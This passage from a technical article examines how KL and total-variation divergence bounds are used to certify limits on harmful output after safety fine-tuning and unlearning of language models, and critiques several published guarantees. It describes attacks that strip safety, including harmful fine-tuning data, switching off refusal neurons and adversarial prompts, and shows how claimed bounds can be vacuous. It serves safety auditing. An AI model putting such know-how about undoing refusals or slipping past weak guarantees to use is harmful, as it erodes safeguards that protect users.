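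The (ε, δ) bound from the previous section, p1 ≤ e^ε p0 + δ, handles this case better, and testers can estimate it in the same way. For a chosen ε, the smallest valid δ is

δ = average over y from P1 of max(0, 1 − e^ε P0(y)/P1(y))

Summing P1(y) − e^ε P0(y) over the harmful answers gives p1 − e^ε p0. This cannot exceed δ, which is the sum of the positive differences over all answers. When ε = 0, δ is the TV. The terms again lie between 0 and 1, so the same confidence limits apply.

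The table compares the ceilings for the bell-curve example, taking p0 = 1% as known. The last column assumes the sample average equals the true value and uses the sharper confidence limit.

| Bound | Ceiling if the divergence is known | 95% ceiling from 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| p0 + TV | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Exact KL | 3.6% | none without an assumption |
| e^ε p0 + δ, with ε = 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.8% |

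The tester has to choose ε before looking at the samples or on a separate set, because trying many values on one sample and reporting the best would invalidate the stated 95% confidence. A larger ε allows for more widespread small changes but also allows a larger multiple of p0, so the best choice depends on p0 and the update.

### When only the top token probabilities are available

Some interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position. The direct TV estimate needs only the probability of each sampled token under both models. The updated model's interface usually reports the probability of the token it has just produced, but that token may be missing from the comparison model's list.

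The missing token's probability could be close to zero, which would make P0(y) close to zero too. To get a valid upper limit, the tester should therefore enter 1 for the whole answer, though this can make the limit much looser. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of being missing, 18% of 200-token answers contain at least one missing token, and the estimate of TV rises by up to 0.18.

The other approach works with next-token distributions, as the Rao–Blackwellized estimator does. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses two such approximations to stop a model from moving too far in a single training step. The binary approximation divides the vocabulary into the sampled token and everything else. The top-K approximation keeps the K most likely tokens and the sampled one, and groups the rest as "other".

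They replace the ratio of the sampled token's probabilities because it is a poor measure of how far the distribution has moved. When a token goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, but only about 0.01 of the probability has moved. When another goes from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is still close to 1, at 0.81, but 0.19 of the probability has moved. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point, that estimates from a single sampled token are unbiased but very noisy, while the binary approximation accounts for the probability that went to other tokens.

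Grouping tokens can lower a divergence but never raise it, and the same is true of grouping answers into harmful and harmless. The binary and top-K approximations are therefore at or below the true value, as is the version in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, which keeps 100 tokens and groups the rest into one bucket. Qi and colleagues found that the binary approximation worked about as well for training as the top-K one with K = 20. Either is therefore good enough for training, but an auditor who needs an upper bound on the divergence has to correct for what is lost by grouping tokens.

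Suppose the tokens outside the list have total probability a under one model and b under the other. Grouped into a single bucket, they contribute ½|a − b| to the TV. Their actual contribution could be as large as ½(a + b), if the two models put that probability on entirely different tokens. The difference is min(a, b), so adding min(a, b) to the bucketed TV at each position gives an upper bound on the next-token TV.

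These corrections add up over the tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues prove that the TV between whole answers is at most the sum, over positions, of the average next-token TV, with all prefixes sampled from either one of the models. If the smaller hidden probability averages 0.001 per token, the correction for a 200-token answer is 0.20. The correction stays below 0.01 only if that average is less than 0.00005.

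KL has no equivalent correction. The bucket leaves out the hidden probability times the KL divergence within the tail, which can be any size. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) describes an alternative that spreads each model's hidden probability evenly over the unlisted tokens. When both models use the same list, this gives the same TV and KL as a single bucket because it makes the two tails identical in shape. The even spread is an assumption about the tail, so the result cannot be used as an upper bound.

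### With text alone

An outside tester who receives only text from the two models can train a classifier to guess which model wrote an answer, then test it on fresh answers. TV limits how often anyone can name the source correctly, so the classifier's accuracy gives a lower bound on TV. With equal numbers of answers from each model, TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. If the classifier is right on 60% of 10,000 fresh answers, TV is at least about 0.18 with 95% confidence.

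Sometimes the frequency of a single completion is enough to give a lower bound on the divergence. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* reports 100,000 answers to harmful requests each from Qwen2.5-14B and the attack-resistant version described above. One completion made up 99.66% of the attack-resistant model's answers, while no completion made up more than 0.03% of the original's. The difference in that completion's frequency therefore puts TV at around 0.996 or more on those requests, before allowing for sampling error.

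A classifier's failure to tell the models apart doesn't show that TV is small, because a better classifier might succeed. Even the best possible analysis of text alone cannot give a useful upper limit on TV when the models have a huge number of possible answers. For example, choosing each of 50 words from two equally likely options gives about 10^15 possible answers. TV is 0 if both models draw uniformly from all of these answers, but 1 if the answers are divided at random into two halves and each model draws uniformly from a different half. With 100,000 answers from each model, the tester will almost certainly see no answer twice in either case, so the samples look alike. A method that gave a small upper limit in the first case would therefore also give one in the second, where TV is 1.

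Real models come close to this situation. Of the 100,000 answers from the original Qwen model, 99,699 were distinct. Real text has regularities that random halves lack, and a tester who assumes that the models differ only in simple ways can rule out many possible differences. But the resulting limit may not hold if that assumption is wrong.

A tester who has only text is also limited in what they can prove about KL in the other direction. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) show that even a tester who knows one distribution completely and has N samples from the other cannot reliably prove a lower bound above log N on the KL divergence from the known distribution to the sampled one, if the bound must hold for all distributions. Their proof replaces the sampled distribution with a mixture that contains the known distribution with weight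 1/N. This makes the divergence at most log N, but in at least a quarter of cases none of the N samples comes from the added part, so the tester cannot detect the change. With 10,000 samples the cap is 9.2 nats. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same cap for testers who have only samples from both distributions.

For safety audits, the cap matters less than the missing upper limit, because a divergence of 9.2 nats is already far too large to give a useful bound on harmful output. A tester who has only text can still count harmful answers, which doesn't require estimating the divergence.

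### Decoding settings and numerical precision

The probabilities in these formulas have to reflect the temperature and truncation actually used. Top-p sampling, a common form of truncation, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the kept tokens' probabilities to sum to 1.

Two examples use a one-token answer with two options. In the first, the more likely option has a probability of 96% under the comparison model and 94% under the updated model. In the second, the update lowers an option's probability from 52% to 48%. The table shows the total variation distance (TV) under different settings.

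| Decoding setting | 96% to 94% | 52% to 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Lowering the temperature can shrink or enlarge the distance, so a measurement at one temperature is not a safe worst case for another. In the first case, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes the comparison model's less likely option, because the likelier one exceeds 95% by itself. The updated model keeps both options and gives 6% of its answers in a form that the comparison model now never produces. KL(P1‖P0) is therefore infinite, although it was 0.0045 nats before truncation.

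*Sparse but Critical* avoids this problem by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each model from an equal mixture of the two and never exceeds log 2. TV also remains finite, because an answer that is impossible under the comparison model contributes 1. Sampling with truncation but scoring with the untruncated probabilities also gives a finite number, but that number is not the divergence between the two truncated distributions or between the two untruncated ones. Testers should not discard answers with an infinite log ratio, because only the updated model gives those answers.

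The estimate also depends on which software calculates the probabilities. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that a training program and a text-generation program calculated from the same weights of a Qwen3 model. The ratios between the two programs' probabilities varied widely for unlikely tokens, although the TV between the next-token distributions was more stable. Rounding and small implementation differences cause such mismatches. In their experiments, reinforcement learning remained stable only when they measured each update against the probabilities from the program that had generated the text. For the same reason, a tester should take P1(y) from the program that sampled y.

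*Distance Estimation for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions* (2023) states how many samples suffice to estimate TV when a tester knows each probability only approximately. If both models' probabilities for each answer are accurate to within 1%, about 9,000 samples give TV to within 0.04 with 95% confidence. But token errors add up over an answer, and 1% accuracy for the whole answer allows a total error of only 0.01 nats in its log probability. For 200 tokens, that is 0.00005 nats per token if the errors all have the same sign.

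Testers can check for numerical error by running the procedure on the comparison model alone, sampling with one program and scoring with the other. The true total variation (TV) distance is then zero, so any positive result comes from the software. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats in an answer's total log ratio would produce an apparent TV of about 0.04, more than three times the sampling margin at 10,000 answers.

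## Checking the guarantees published for unlearning and safety fine-tuning

Pinsker's inequality holds for any two models, so a theorem built on it supports a particular training method only if that method keeps the divergence small. Several papers prove such a theorem for their own method. The inequality in these papers is usually correct, and most of the problems are in the steps that connect it to the training.

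### A bound with a guardrail term

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) is about companies that fine-tune a model on data uploaded by customers, some of which may be harmful. Its method, STAR-DSS, uses a guardrail model, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. After every five tokens of a training answer, the guardrail gives a score V between 0 and 1 for how safe the answer looks so far. The training loss for those five tokens is

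V × (imitation loss) + (1 − V) × λ × (KL divergence from the original model)

The imitation loss is the usual negative log probability of the training tokens, and λ sets the weight of the KL penalty. The model learns to copy the safe passages, while the KL penalty on the unsafe passages keeps it close to the original model.

With P0 as the original model and P1 as the fine-tuned one, the paper's theorem is

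p1 ≤ p0 + √(2 KL(P1‖P0)) + δ

where δ is the guardrail's worst-case miss rate, the highest probability that it passes any given harmful chunk as safe.

The theorem would still be true, and tighter, without the δ. The proof divides harmful answers into those with at least one chunk that the guardrail flags and those with none. It bounds the first group with a lemma that already covers all harmful answers, then adds δ for the second group. The paper also doubles the square-root term from Pinsker's inequality "for tidiness". At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of a harmful answer to rise by 10 percentage points, while the theorem allows 20 points plus δ.

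Taken literally, δ is probably 1. The guardrail always gives the same text the same score, so it misses a given chunk either every time or never, and a single missed chunk makes the worst case 1. The guardrails in the paper missed 3–18% of the answers in PureBad, a dataset of only harmful answers.

Without δ, the bound has no term for the guardrail or the new loss. It applies equally to a model that a company has fine-tuned in the ordinary way, though the KL divergence would be larger. The same lemma also covers an earlier method that penalises changes to the first few tokens on a fixed schedule, although the paper claims that method offers no such guarantee.

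### From the training loss to the divergence

What could set STAR-DSS apart is evidence that its training keeps the KL divergence small. The paper offers this inequality:

KL(P1‖P0) ≤ average loss / (λ × τ)

Here τ is the smallest value of 1 − V over all chunks. If the guardrail scores any chunk as fully safe, τ is zero and the limit is infinite. Scores very close to 1 are common. On answers to school mathematics problems, the average score stayed near 1 throughout.

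Suppose the highest score is 0.999, so τ is 0.001, and λ is 0.5, the paper's usual setting. If the average loss is 50 nats per answer, the inequality limits the KL divergence to 100,000 nats. Lowering the limit to 2 nats would require a loss of 0.001 nats per answer, and Pinsker's inequality is still vacuous at 2 nats. The limit is weak because the method's loss contains no KL penalty where V is 1, so the model can move any distance from the original there.

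The KL in the inequality is also measured on the wrong samples. KL(P1‖P0) is an average over answers that the updated model writes, but the training loss measures divergence on answers from the customer's dataset. Suppose the original model begins 10% of its answers with "Sure", and 1% of those answers are harmful. The updated model also begins 10% of its answers with "Sure", but all of those are harmful. If no training answer begins with "Sure" and the models are otherwise identical, the KL measured in training is zero, while the true KL(P1‖P0) is 0.46 nats and the harmful output rate rises from 0.1% to 10%.

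A company could avoid both problems by ignoring the training loss and measuring the divergence directly, using answers sampled from the finished model. The bound would then hold, but it would no longer depend on how the company trained the model.

The method itself worked well in the experiments. The next table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after training on PureBad. HEx-PHI and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the model's answers.

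| Model | Safe answers, HEx-PHI | Safe answers, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.45% | 90.19% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.85% | 3.27% |
| Fine-tuning without the answers flagged by the guardrail | 56.36% | 79.23% |
| STAR-DSS | 72.12% | 89.42% |

STAR-DSS was also less sensitive than the filtering method to the choice of guardrail. With a guardrail that missed more harmful answers, safety fell by 22.88 points for the filtering method and 3.84 points for STAR-DSS.

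The paper interprets its theorem to mean that a stronger KL penalty limits harm more tightly. Its test of different weights used a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful answers:

| KL weight λ | Safe answers, HEx-PHI | Safe answers, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.12% | 94.04% |
| 0.5 | 85.45% | 95.00% |
| 1 | 83.94% | 94.04% |
| 2 | 71.21% | 82.12% |

The strongest penalty gave the least safe model. A small divergence from the original model also limits improvement, and the original answered only 75.45% of the HEx-PHI requests safely. That could explain why a heavy penalty would bring the score back to about 75%, but not why the score fell below that. The published results don't include KL divergences, so they don't show whether the strongest penalty kept the model closest to the original.

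At the best setting, the share of harmful answers fell from 24.55% to 14.55%. The binary KL between those rates is 0.030 nats, so the divergence on these requests is at least that large, subject to sampling error. With a divergence of 0.030 nats, the theorem's upper bound on the harmful output rate is 49%, even without δ, so the test result is much better evidence of safety than the theorem.

### A KL penalty is not a KL constraint

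*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) uses a KL bound to address a different risk, that unlearning will damage a model's useful abilities. To make a model forget a person, the paper's method, PURGE, first compiles 50 names and terms closely associated with that person. The model then answers each question about the person several times. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains none of the listed names or terms and 0 otherwise, and training favours answers that score above the average for their question.

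The paper's theorem states that for any measure of usefulness between 0 and 1, the average score on the prompts to be retained changes by at most √(KL(P1‖P0)/2), which is a correct use of Pinsker's inequality. The paper puts the KL divergence at about 0.05 nats, which limits the change to 0.158. It calls this a 16% relative drop, but the drop is absolute. On a truthfulness test where the original model scored 0.348, a fall of 0.158 would be a 45% relative drop.

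Their proof treats the KL penalty in training as if it capped the divergence. A penalty subtracts β × KL from the reward, where β is the weight. If the finished model has at least as high a penalised reward as the original, then

KL(P1‖P0) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β

With rewards between 0 and 1, the gain is at most 1. A weight of 0.1 therefore guarantees only a divergence of at most 10 nats, and guaranteeing at most 0.05 nats for every possible gain would take a weight of 20. The same weight can lead to very different divergences. With a weight of β = 0.1, the ideal solution to the penalised problem multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by about 22,000. KL(P1‖P0) is then 0.69 nats if the original model already gives such answers half the time, and 4.6 nats if it gives them 1% of the time.

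With a constraint, the developer instead fixes a maximum divergence and rejects or scales back any update that exceeds it, however much reward the update would gain. The guarantee is then as reliable as the measurement of the divergence.

Even the limit from the penalty requires a fixed reference model. PURGE's algorithm makes the current model the new reference at the start of each round, so the original model remains the reference throughout only if there is a single round. With more rounds, the penalty discourages large steps within each round but does not limit the total drift.

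Small steps can add up quickly. The next table shows the worst case for an answer that starts at 1% probability, if each round moves the model 0.05 nats from where that round began.

| Rounds completed | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 56% |

A developer who logs only the penalty would see 0.05 nats in each of the five rounds, but after the fifth, the KL divergence from the original model is 1.9 nats, almost eight times the sum of the five steps.

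The prompts also differ. PURGE applies the penalty to questions about the person to be forgotten, whereas the theorem needs the divergence on prompts where the model should perform as before. A small divergence on questions about Stephen King doesn't show that the model still answers mathematics questions as before. It would also limit how much the model forgets about King, because the same inequality would prevent its average recall on those questions from falling by more than 16 points.

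The bound also depends on whether 0.05 nats is the total for a whole answer or an average per token. The paper's KL formula applies to one token at a time. If 0.05 is a per-token average, a 40-token answer has a divergence of 2 nats, and the bound rules out no shift in probability.

Zaradoukas and colleagues tested PURGE by using it to make Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, forget famous people. The table compares PURGE with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make its own descriptions of the person less likely. Lower scores are better in the first two rows, and higher scores are better in the rest.

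| Score (0 to 1) | Original | PURGE | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the person, plain questions | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.257 |
| Recall of the person, adversarial prompts | 0.601 | 0.481 | 0.369 |
| Recall of related facts | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.457 |
| General knowledge | 0.680 | 0.644 | 0.683 |
| Reasoning | 0.428 | 0.418 | 0.430 |
| Truthfulness | 0.348 | 0.327 | 0.339 |

PURGE preserved related facts better than NPO but forgot much less. The utility scores fell by at most 3.6 points, which Zaradoukas and colleagues say confirms their theorem. However, staying within the 16-point limit does not show that the divergence used to calculate it was measured correctly.

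On TOFU, a second unlearning benchmark, PURGE hardly changed the model's forgetting score. The score rose from about 10⁻²² to about 10⁻¹⁹, while a retrained model scores 1. The model kept almost all of its utility (0.5990, against 0.5992 before), as expected of a model that barely changes.

Zaradoukas and colleagues also prove a more direct result, that each update reduces the probability of forbidden answers by at least a fixed fraction, so that it eventually approaches zero. The proof assumes this reduction follows from the zero reward and from clipping, a standard method of limiting the size of each update. But clipping sets no minimum size for an update. If all the sampled answers to a question contain a forbidden term, or none do, every reward equals the group average and the training signal is zero. When a question has a 1% chance of a forbidden answer, 92% of groups of eight answers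 contain none, so most groups provide no training signal to reduce that chance further.

They acknowledge that forbidden answers don't disappear in practice and explain this with a version of the theorem in which some of the original model is mixed back in after each update. In the long run, that version guarantees only that forbidden answers are no more likely than under the original model.

### Comparing with a filtered model

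In its appendix, *ThinkSafe* bounds the fine-tuned model's harmful output rate without needing a small divergence from the original model. The original model generates the training data. For harmful requests, the method adds an instruction to refuse, samples answers, and discards those that the guardrail Llama Guard 3 classifies as unsafe. The model then trains on the remaining answers without the extra instruction.

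The comparison model P0 is thus the original model with the added instruction and the filter. By construction, it never gives an answer that the guardrail rejects, so p0 is exactly zero. The binary KL between a rate of zero and a rate of p1 is −log(1 − p1), which cannot exceed KL(P0‖P1). Rearranging gives the paper's bound:

p1 ≤ 1 − e^(−KL(P0‖P1))

A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the harmful output rate to 2%, whereas Pinsker's inequality limits it only to 10%. The order of the two distributions is essential because KL(P1‖P0) would be infinite if the fine-tuned model had any chance of giving a rejected answer.

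The assumptions are mild. The filter must be fixed and accept at least some answers, and the set of possible answers must be finite. Training also reduces the relevant divergence, KL(P0‖P1). The average loss on answers from P0 equals this divergence plus the entropy of P0, a measure of its randomness that training cannot change. Any reduction in the loss on fresh answers therefore reduces the divergence by the same amount.

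*ThinkSafe* points out that the training loss still does not measure the divergence. The model trains on the same finite set of answers for three epochs (complete passes through the data), so it may fit those answers better than new ones. A tester can estimate the divergence by drawing new filtered answers and averaging the log ratio of their probabilities under the two models. P0's probability for an accepted answer is the answer's probability before filtering, divided by the share of answers that pass. As before, the sample may miss rare answers with very large log ratios.

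Test results give a lower bound on this divergence. The table uses HarmBench results and the average accuracy on four reasoning tests. The last column is −log(1 − p1), where p1 is the harmful output rate after training.

| Qwen3 model | Harmful answers, before → after | Reasoning, before → after | Least KL(P0‖P1) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.44% → 40.37% | 44.95% → 43.97% | 0.52 |
| 1.7B | 52.66% → 28.74% | 64.87% → 64.39% | 0.34 |
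| 4B | 38.21% → 9.63% | 74.47% → 77.18% | 0.10 |
| 8B | 35.05% → 9.14% | 76.08% → 78.42% | 0.10 |

The smallest model clearly did not learn to imitate its own filtered output on these requests, because a perfect imitation would give no rejected answers. The filter and the judge in these tests were both versions of Llama Guard 3. This fits the theory, which concerns answers that the filter rejects, but neither the bound nor the results would include harm that Llama Guard fails to detect.

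For harmless prompts, the method omits the extra instruction, and the appendix limits the TV distance between the fine-tuned and original models:

TV ≤ √(KL(P0‖P1)/2) + (1 − α)

Here α is the share of the original model's answers that pass the filter. The first term accounts for imperfect training, and the second accounts for the answers that the filter removed. With a KL divergence of 0.02 nats and 99% of answers accepted, no score between 0 and 1 can change by more than 0.11.

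The main theorem in *ThinkSafe* concerns the training data. It shows that the model's own filtered answers are closer to the original model, in average KL, than a teacher model's would be, provided the refusal instruction does not distort the relative probabilities of the accepted answers too much. *ThinkSafe* states that a lower divergence here does not by itself determine how well the trained model performs. On one 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for example, a method with a teacher had a better safety average than *ThinkSafe* but harmed reasoning more.

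The method also assumes that the original model can recognise harm when told to refuse. *ThinkSafe* acknowledges that this may not hold for models without earlier safety training.

### A divergence within one model

A small KL divergence in a paper on safety fine-tuning may be between two versions of the fine-tuned model, rather than between that model and the original. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) defends against attackers who have a model's weights and switch off the neurons responsible for refusals. It repeatedly finds the 5% of neurons in each layer that best indicate a harmful request, sets them to zero, and trains the model to refuse without them. A KL penalty keeps the model's output with these neurons off close to its output with them on.

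The theorem compares upper bounds on an attack's success rate with and without the defence. Suppose a layer has s safety neurons, an attacker can exploit each one independently with probability a, and the method has identified a fraction ρ of them. The chance of exploiting at least one is

- without the defence: 1 − (1 − a)^s
- with the defence: 1 − (1 − a)^((1−ρ)s)

The theorem requires √(2η) to be at most the difference between these two chances, where η is the KL divergence between the two ways of running the model. Under this condition, the upper bound on the attack's success is no higher with the defence than without it. For 100 neurons, a = 2% and ρ = 80%, the chances are 87% and 33%, so η can be at most 0.14 nats.

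Most of the reduction comes from assuming that the attacker can exploit only the neurons the method has not identified. The released model still has all its neurons, and the attacker can interfere with any of them. Training the model to refuse without the identified neurons makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it. The theorem also assumes that the attacker's changes are small and confined to safety neurons. A lower upper bound also does not show that the actual success rate is lower, since the rate can lie anywhere below either bound.

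Pinsker's inequality would support a simpler claim. If η is 0.02 nats for whole answers, switching off that set of neurons raises the harmful output rate by at most 10 percentage points. This would not bound the effect of fine-tuning, or of an attacker switching off a different set.

The experiments provide stronger support. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that removes safety neurons succeeded on 89% of harmful requests without a defence, 22% with the best earlier defence and 4% with NeuronGuard. Accuracy on the task used for fine-tuning fell from 93% to 92%. When Gao and colleagues identified the safety neurons once instead of updating the set during training, the attack succeeded 29% of the time.

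### A checklist for published bounds

- **Order:** Is the divergence KL(P1‖P0) or KL(P0‖P1)? Pinsker's inequality accepts either, but the exact limits on p1 do not.
- **Samples:** Do the answers come from the first distribution named in the KL? Text from a training set cannot replace them.
- **Reference:** Is P0 the same model from start to finish, and what is its harmful output rate?
- **Penalty or constraint:** Did anyone measure the finished model's divergence or enforce a maximum? A penalty weight alone is not enough.
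- **Prompts:** Do the prompts used to measure the divergence come from the distribution that the claim is about, or only from the training data?

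## Checking whether the bound still says anything for long answers

A published bound can pass every check on that list and still not rule out any probability of harmful outputs when answers are long, because the KL divergence between two models grows with answer length.

### How divergence adds up over tokens

A model's probability for an answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log ratio between two models is a sum over token positions. Write sₜ for the prompt together with all the tokens before position t. Then

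log [P1(y | x) / P0(y | x)] = Σ log [P1(yₜ | sₜ) / P0(yₜ | sₜ)]

KL(P1‖P0) is the average of this sum over prompts and the updated model's answers, and we can average each position separately. Hold sₜ fixed and average the log ratio over the next token, drawn from the updated model. The result is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Then average over sₜ, whose tokens also come from the updated model. Adding up the positions gives the chain rule:

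KL(P1‖P0) = Σ average over sₜ from P1 of KL(P1(· | sₜ)‖P0(· | sₜ))

Positions after the end of an answer contribute zero. No term is negative, so a longer answer, or a further answer to the same request, can raise the total but not lower it. For KL(P0‖P1), the earlier tokens must be sampled from the comparison model, P0.

Multiplying a per-token average by the average answer length gives the total KL divergence only if the average weights every token equally. Suppose half the answers are 20-token refusals with 0.05 nats per token, and half are 980-token explanations with 0.001. Each refusal totals 1 nat and each explanation 0.98, so the KL divergence is 0.99 nats. The average over all tokens is 0.00198 nats, and multiplying it by the average length of 500 gives the correct total. Averaging within each answer first gives 0.0255 nats per token and a total of 12.8, about 13 times too high. If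 the two rates were swapped, the same mistake would roughly halve the total.

### 500 tokens at 0.01 nats each

At a position with two equally likely words, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise one of them from 50% to about 57%, a change few readers would notice at one word. But over a 500-token answer, an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats. Pinsker's inequality is then vacuous, since it allows a shift of 158 percentage points, and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound allows 99.7. Knowing p0 doesn't help much either, because with 5 nats an update can raise the probability of an event to 100% if it was at least 0.67% under the comparison model.

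The table shows how quickly the limits weaken as answers get longer, at 0.01 nats per token. The last column gives the average KL divergence per token at which Pinsker's inequality would limit any shift to 10 percentage points.

| Tokens | Total KL(P1‖P0) (nats) | Pinsker's limit on the shift | Exact ceiling on p1 for p0 = 1% | Average needed for 10 points (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
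| 1 | 0.01 | 7 points | 2.7% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22 points | 8.1% | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 50 points | 22% | 0.0004 |
| 200 | 2 | none | 58% | 0.0001 |
| 500 | 5 | none | 100% | 0.00004 |

An average of 0.00004 nats would change the probability of either of two equally likely words by less than half a percentage point. Guaranteeing that a harmful output rate of 1% does not double requires an even smaller average, because the total can be at most 0.0039 nats, or 0.000008 per token over 500 tokens.

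A budget this tight may leave the model little room to learn. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how to preserve refusals when the fine-tuning data includes harmful examples. They found that a KL penalty on all tokens failed to do this when it was weak and kept the model from learning its new task when it was strong.

### Per-token and first-token figures

Papers and training logs often report the KL divergence per token, or at the first token only. Pinsker's inequality turns such a figure into a bound on how much probabilities can change at one token, which is easy to mistake for a bound on whole answers.

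Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used GRPO with a KL penalty to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, refuse more harmful requests. The logged KL(P1‖P0) stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. The training answers averaged about 750 to 790 tokens, so a per-token average of 0.0019 means 1.4 to 1.5 nats per answer. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of harmful output to 84 to 87 percentage points, whereas applying it to the per-token figure would give a limit of only 3 points. Even the exact calculation would let a harmful output rate of 1% rise to about 46%. Reasoning models can also write much longer answers. The tests allowed up to 8,192 tokens, and an answer that long would total nearly 16 nats at the same average.

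These totals are rough because the training program sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p truncation but calculated the KL from the unadjusted probabilities. Latif and colleagues therefore treat the logged value as a diagnostic, not an unbiased estimate. They also point out that it gives no information about harm in ordinary chat, because the training prompts included an instruction to refuse harmful requests and ordinary prompts do not. On 200 harmful test prompts without that instruction, the unsafe rate was 15.4% before training and 15.2% after, and the 95% interval for the change was −1.9 to +1.6 points. The evidence that the rate stayed nearly constant therefore comes from counting unsafe answers, not from the KL.

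A first-token figure can also mislead because the first token may almost always be the same. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B so that a small test would forecast its worst failures more accurately, and compared this with training that only makes failures less likely. On ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the KL divergence from the original model at the first generated token was 0.0064 nats for their method and 0.95 nats for the simpler one. But the original model's first token is, with probability 0.999, a marker that opens a block of reasoning, so the figure mostly reflects whether the updated model still produces that marker.

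With reasoning switched off, the divergence at the first token of the reply was 1.35 nats for the paper's method and 2.44 for the simpler one, so the ratio between them fell from about 150 to less than 2. A divergence "from" the original model could be computed in either direction, but Pinsker's inequality holds for both. It limits the change in probability for a single token to 6 percentage points at 0.0064 nats and 82 percentage points at 1.35 nats.

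The choice of token also matters when the KL divergence is a training penalty. In early runs on prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum penalised divergence at the first generated token, and the models' replies collapsed under both methods. In later runs they penalised it at the first token of the reply instead, and the models kept answering normally, but these runs also differed from the early ones in other ways.

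### Where in an answer the change falls

*Sparse but Critical* found near-zero divergence at most token positions after reinforcement learning on mathematics, but the total over an answer need not be small. If a 500-token answer has a total divergence of 5 nats and 98% of its positions contribute nothing, the other ten average 0.5 nats each. The paper's values can't be summed to get a KL divergence, because it measured Jensen–Shannon divergence on truncated distributions, along the trained models' own answers to competition problems. The average divergence was highest near the start of an answer and rose slightly again at the end, but individual answers varied widely. Fine-tuning on example answers changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

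A few changed tokens can determine how an answer turns out. When researchers replaced a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it generated answers, the answers gradually recovered the gains from training. Putting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers removed those gains.

Refusal could depend on even fewer tokens. Suppose the first token determines whether a model complies with a harmful request, and an update raises the probability of complying from 1% to 50% but leaves every later next-token distribution unchanged. This takes 1.61 nats, all at the first token. If answers average 500 tokens, the training log would show 0.0032 nats per token.

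Fine-tuning can produce this pattern on harmful prompts even when the training data looks harmless. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked ordinary instruction data by how much each example was likely to weaken refusals, then fine-tuned models on the 1,000 riskiest or the 1,000 least risky examples. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the token-by-token KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models stayed low after training on the least risky examples but was large after training on the riskiest ones, especially in the first few tokens.

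The graph doesn't give the total KL divergence for whole answers, but the harmful output rates give a minimum. Training Llama 3 8B on the riskiest examples from the Dolly dataset raised its harmful output rate on HEx-PHI from 5.86% to 91.00%. If these rates come from sampled answers, KL(P1‖P0) on those requests is at least 2.28 nats, subject to sampling error. Training on the least risky examples lowered the rate to 1.38%, which gives a minimum of only 0.026 nats.

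### Which measured divergences leave a useful limit

By the chain rule, the divergence over a whole answer is at least as large as the divergence at its first token. The first-token divergence can therefore be used to calculate the tightest limit Pinsker's inequality could give for whole answers, but not the actual limit. Test results can also give a minimum for the whole-answer divergence. The attack-resistant version of Qwen2.5-14B answered almost all harmful requests with one completion that the original model hardly ever gave, so KL(P1‖P0) on those requests must be at least about 8.1 nats, before allowing for sampling error.

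The next table includes a version of Schwarzer and Niekum's method that they designed to change the model as little as possible. Its two values come from separate experiments, one on a game where the model must protect a password and one on toxic prompts. The last column gives the tightest limit that Pinsker's inequality could place on the shift for a whole answer.

| Update | Prompts | Measurement | Nats | Best possible limit |
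|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B, safety training | Training prompts with a safety instruction | Per-token average, KL(P1‖P0), multiplied by length | 1.4–1.5 | 84–87 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B, forecast training | Ordinary | First token of reply, order open | 1.35 | 82 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B, direct risk reduction | Ordinary | First token of reply, order open | 2.44 | none |
| Qwen3-0.6B, minimal-change training | Ordinary | First token of reply, order open | 0.025 and 0.052 | 11 and 16 points |
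| Llama 3 8B, riskiest ordinary data | Harmful | Minimum KL(P1‖P0) from harm rates | 2.28 | none |
| Llama 3 8B, least risky ordinary data | Harmful | Minimum KL(P1‖P0) from harm rates | 0.026 | 11 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B, attack-resistant training | Harmful | Minimum KL(P1‖P0) from one completion | 8.1 | none |

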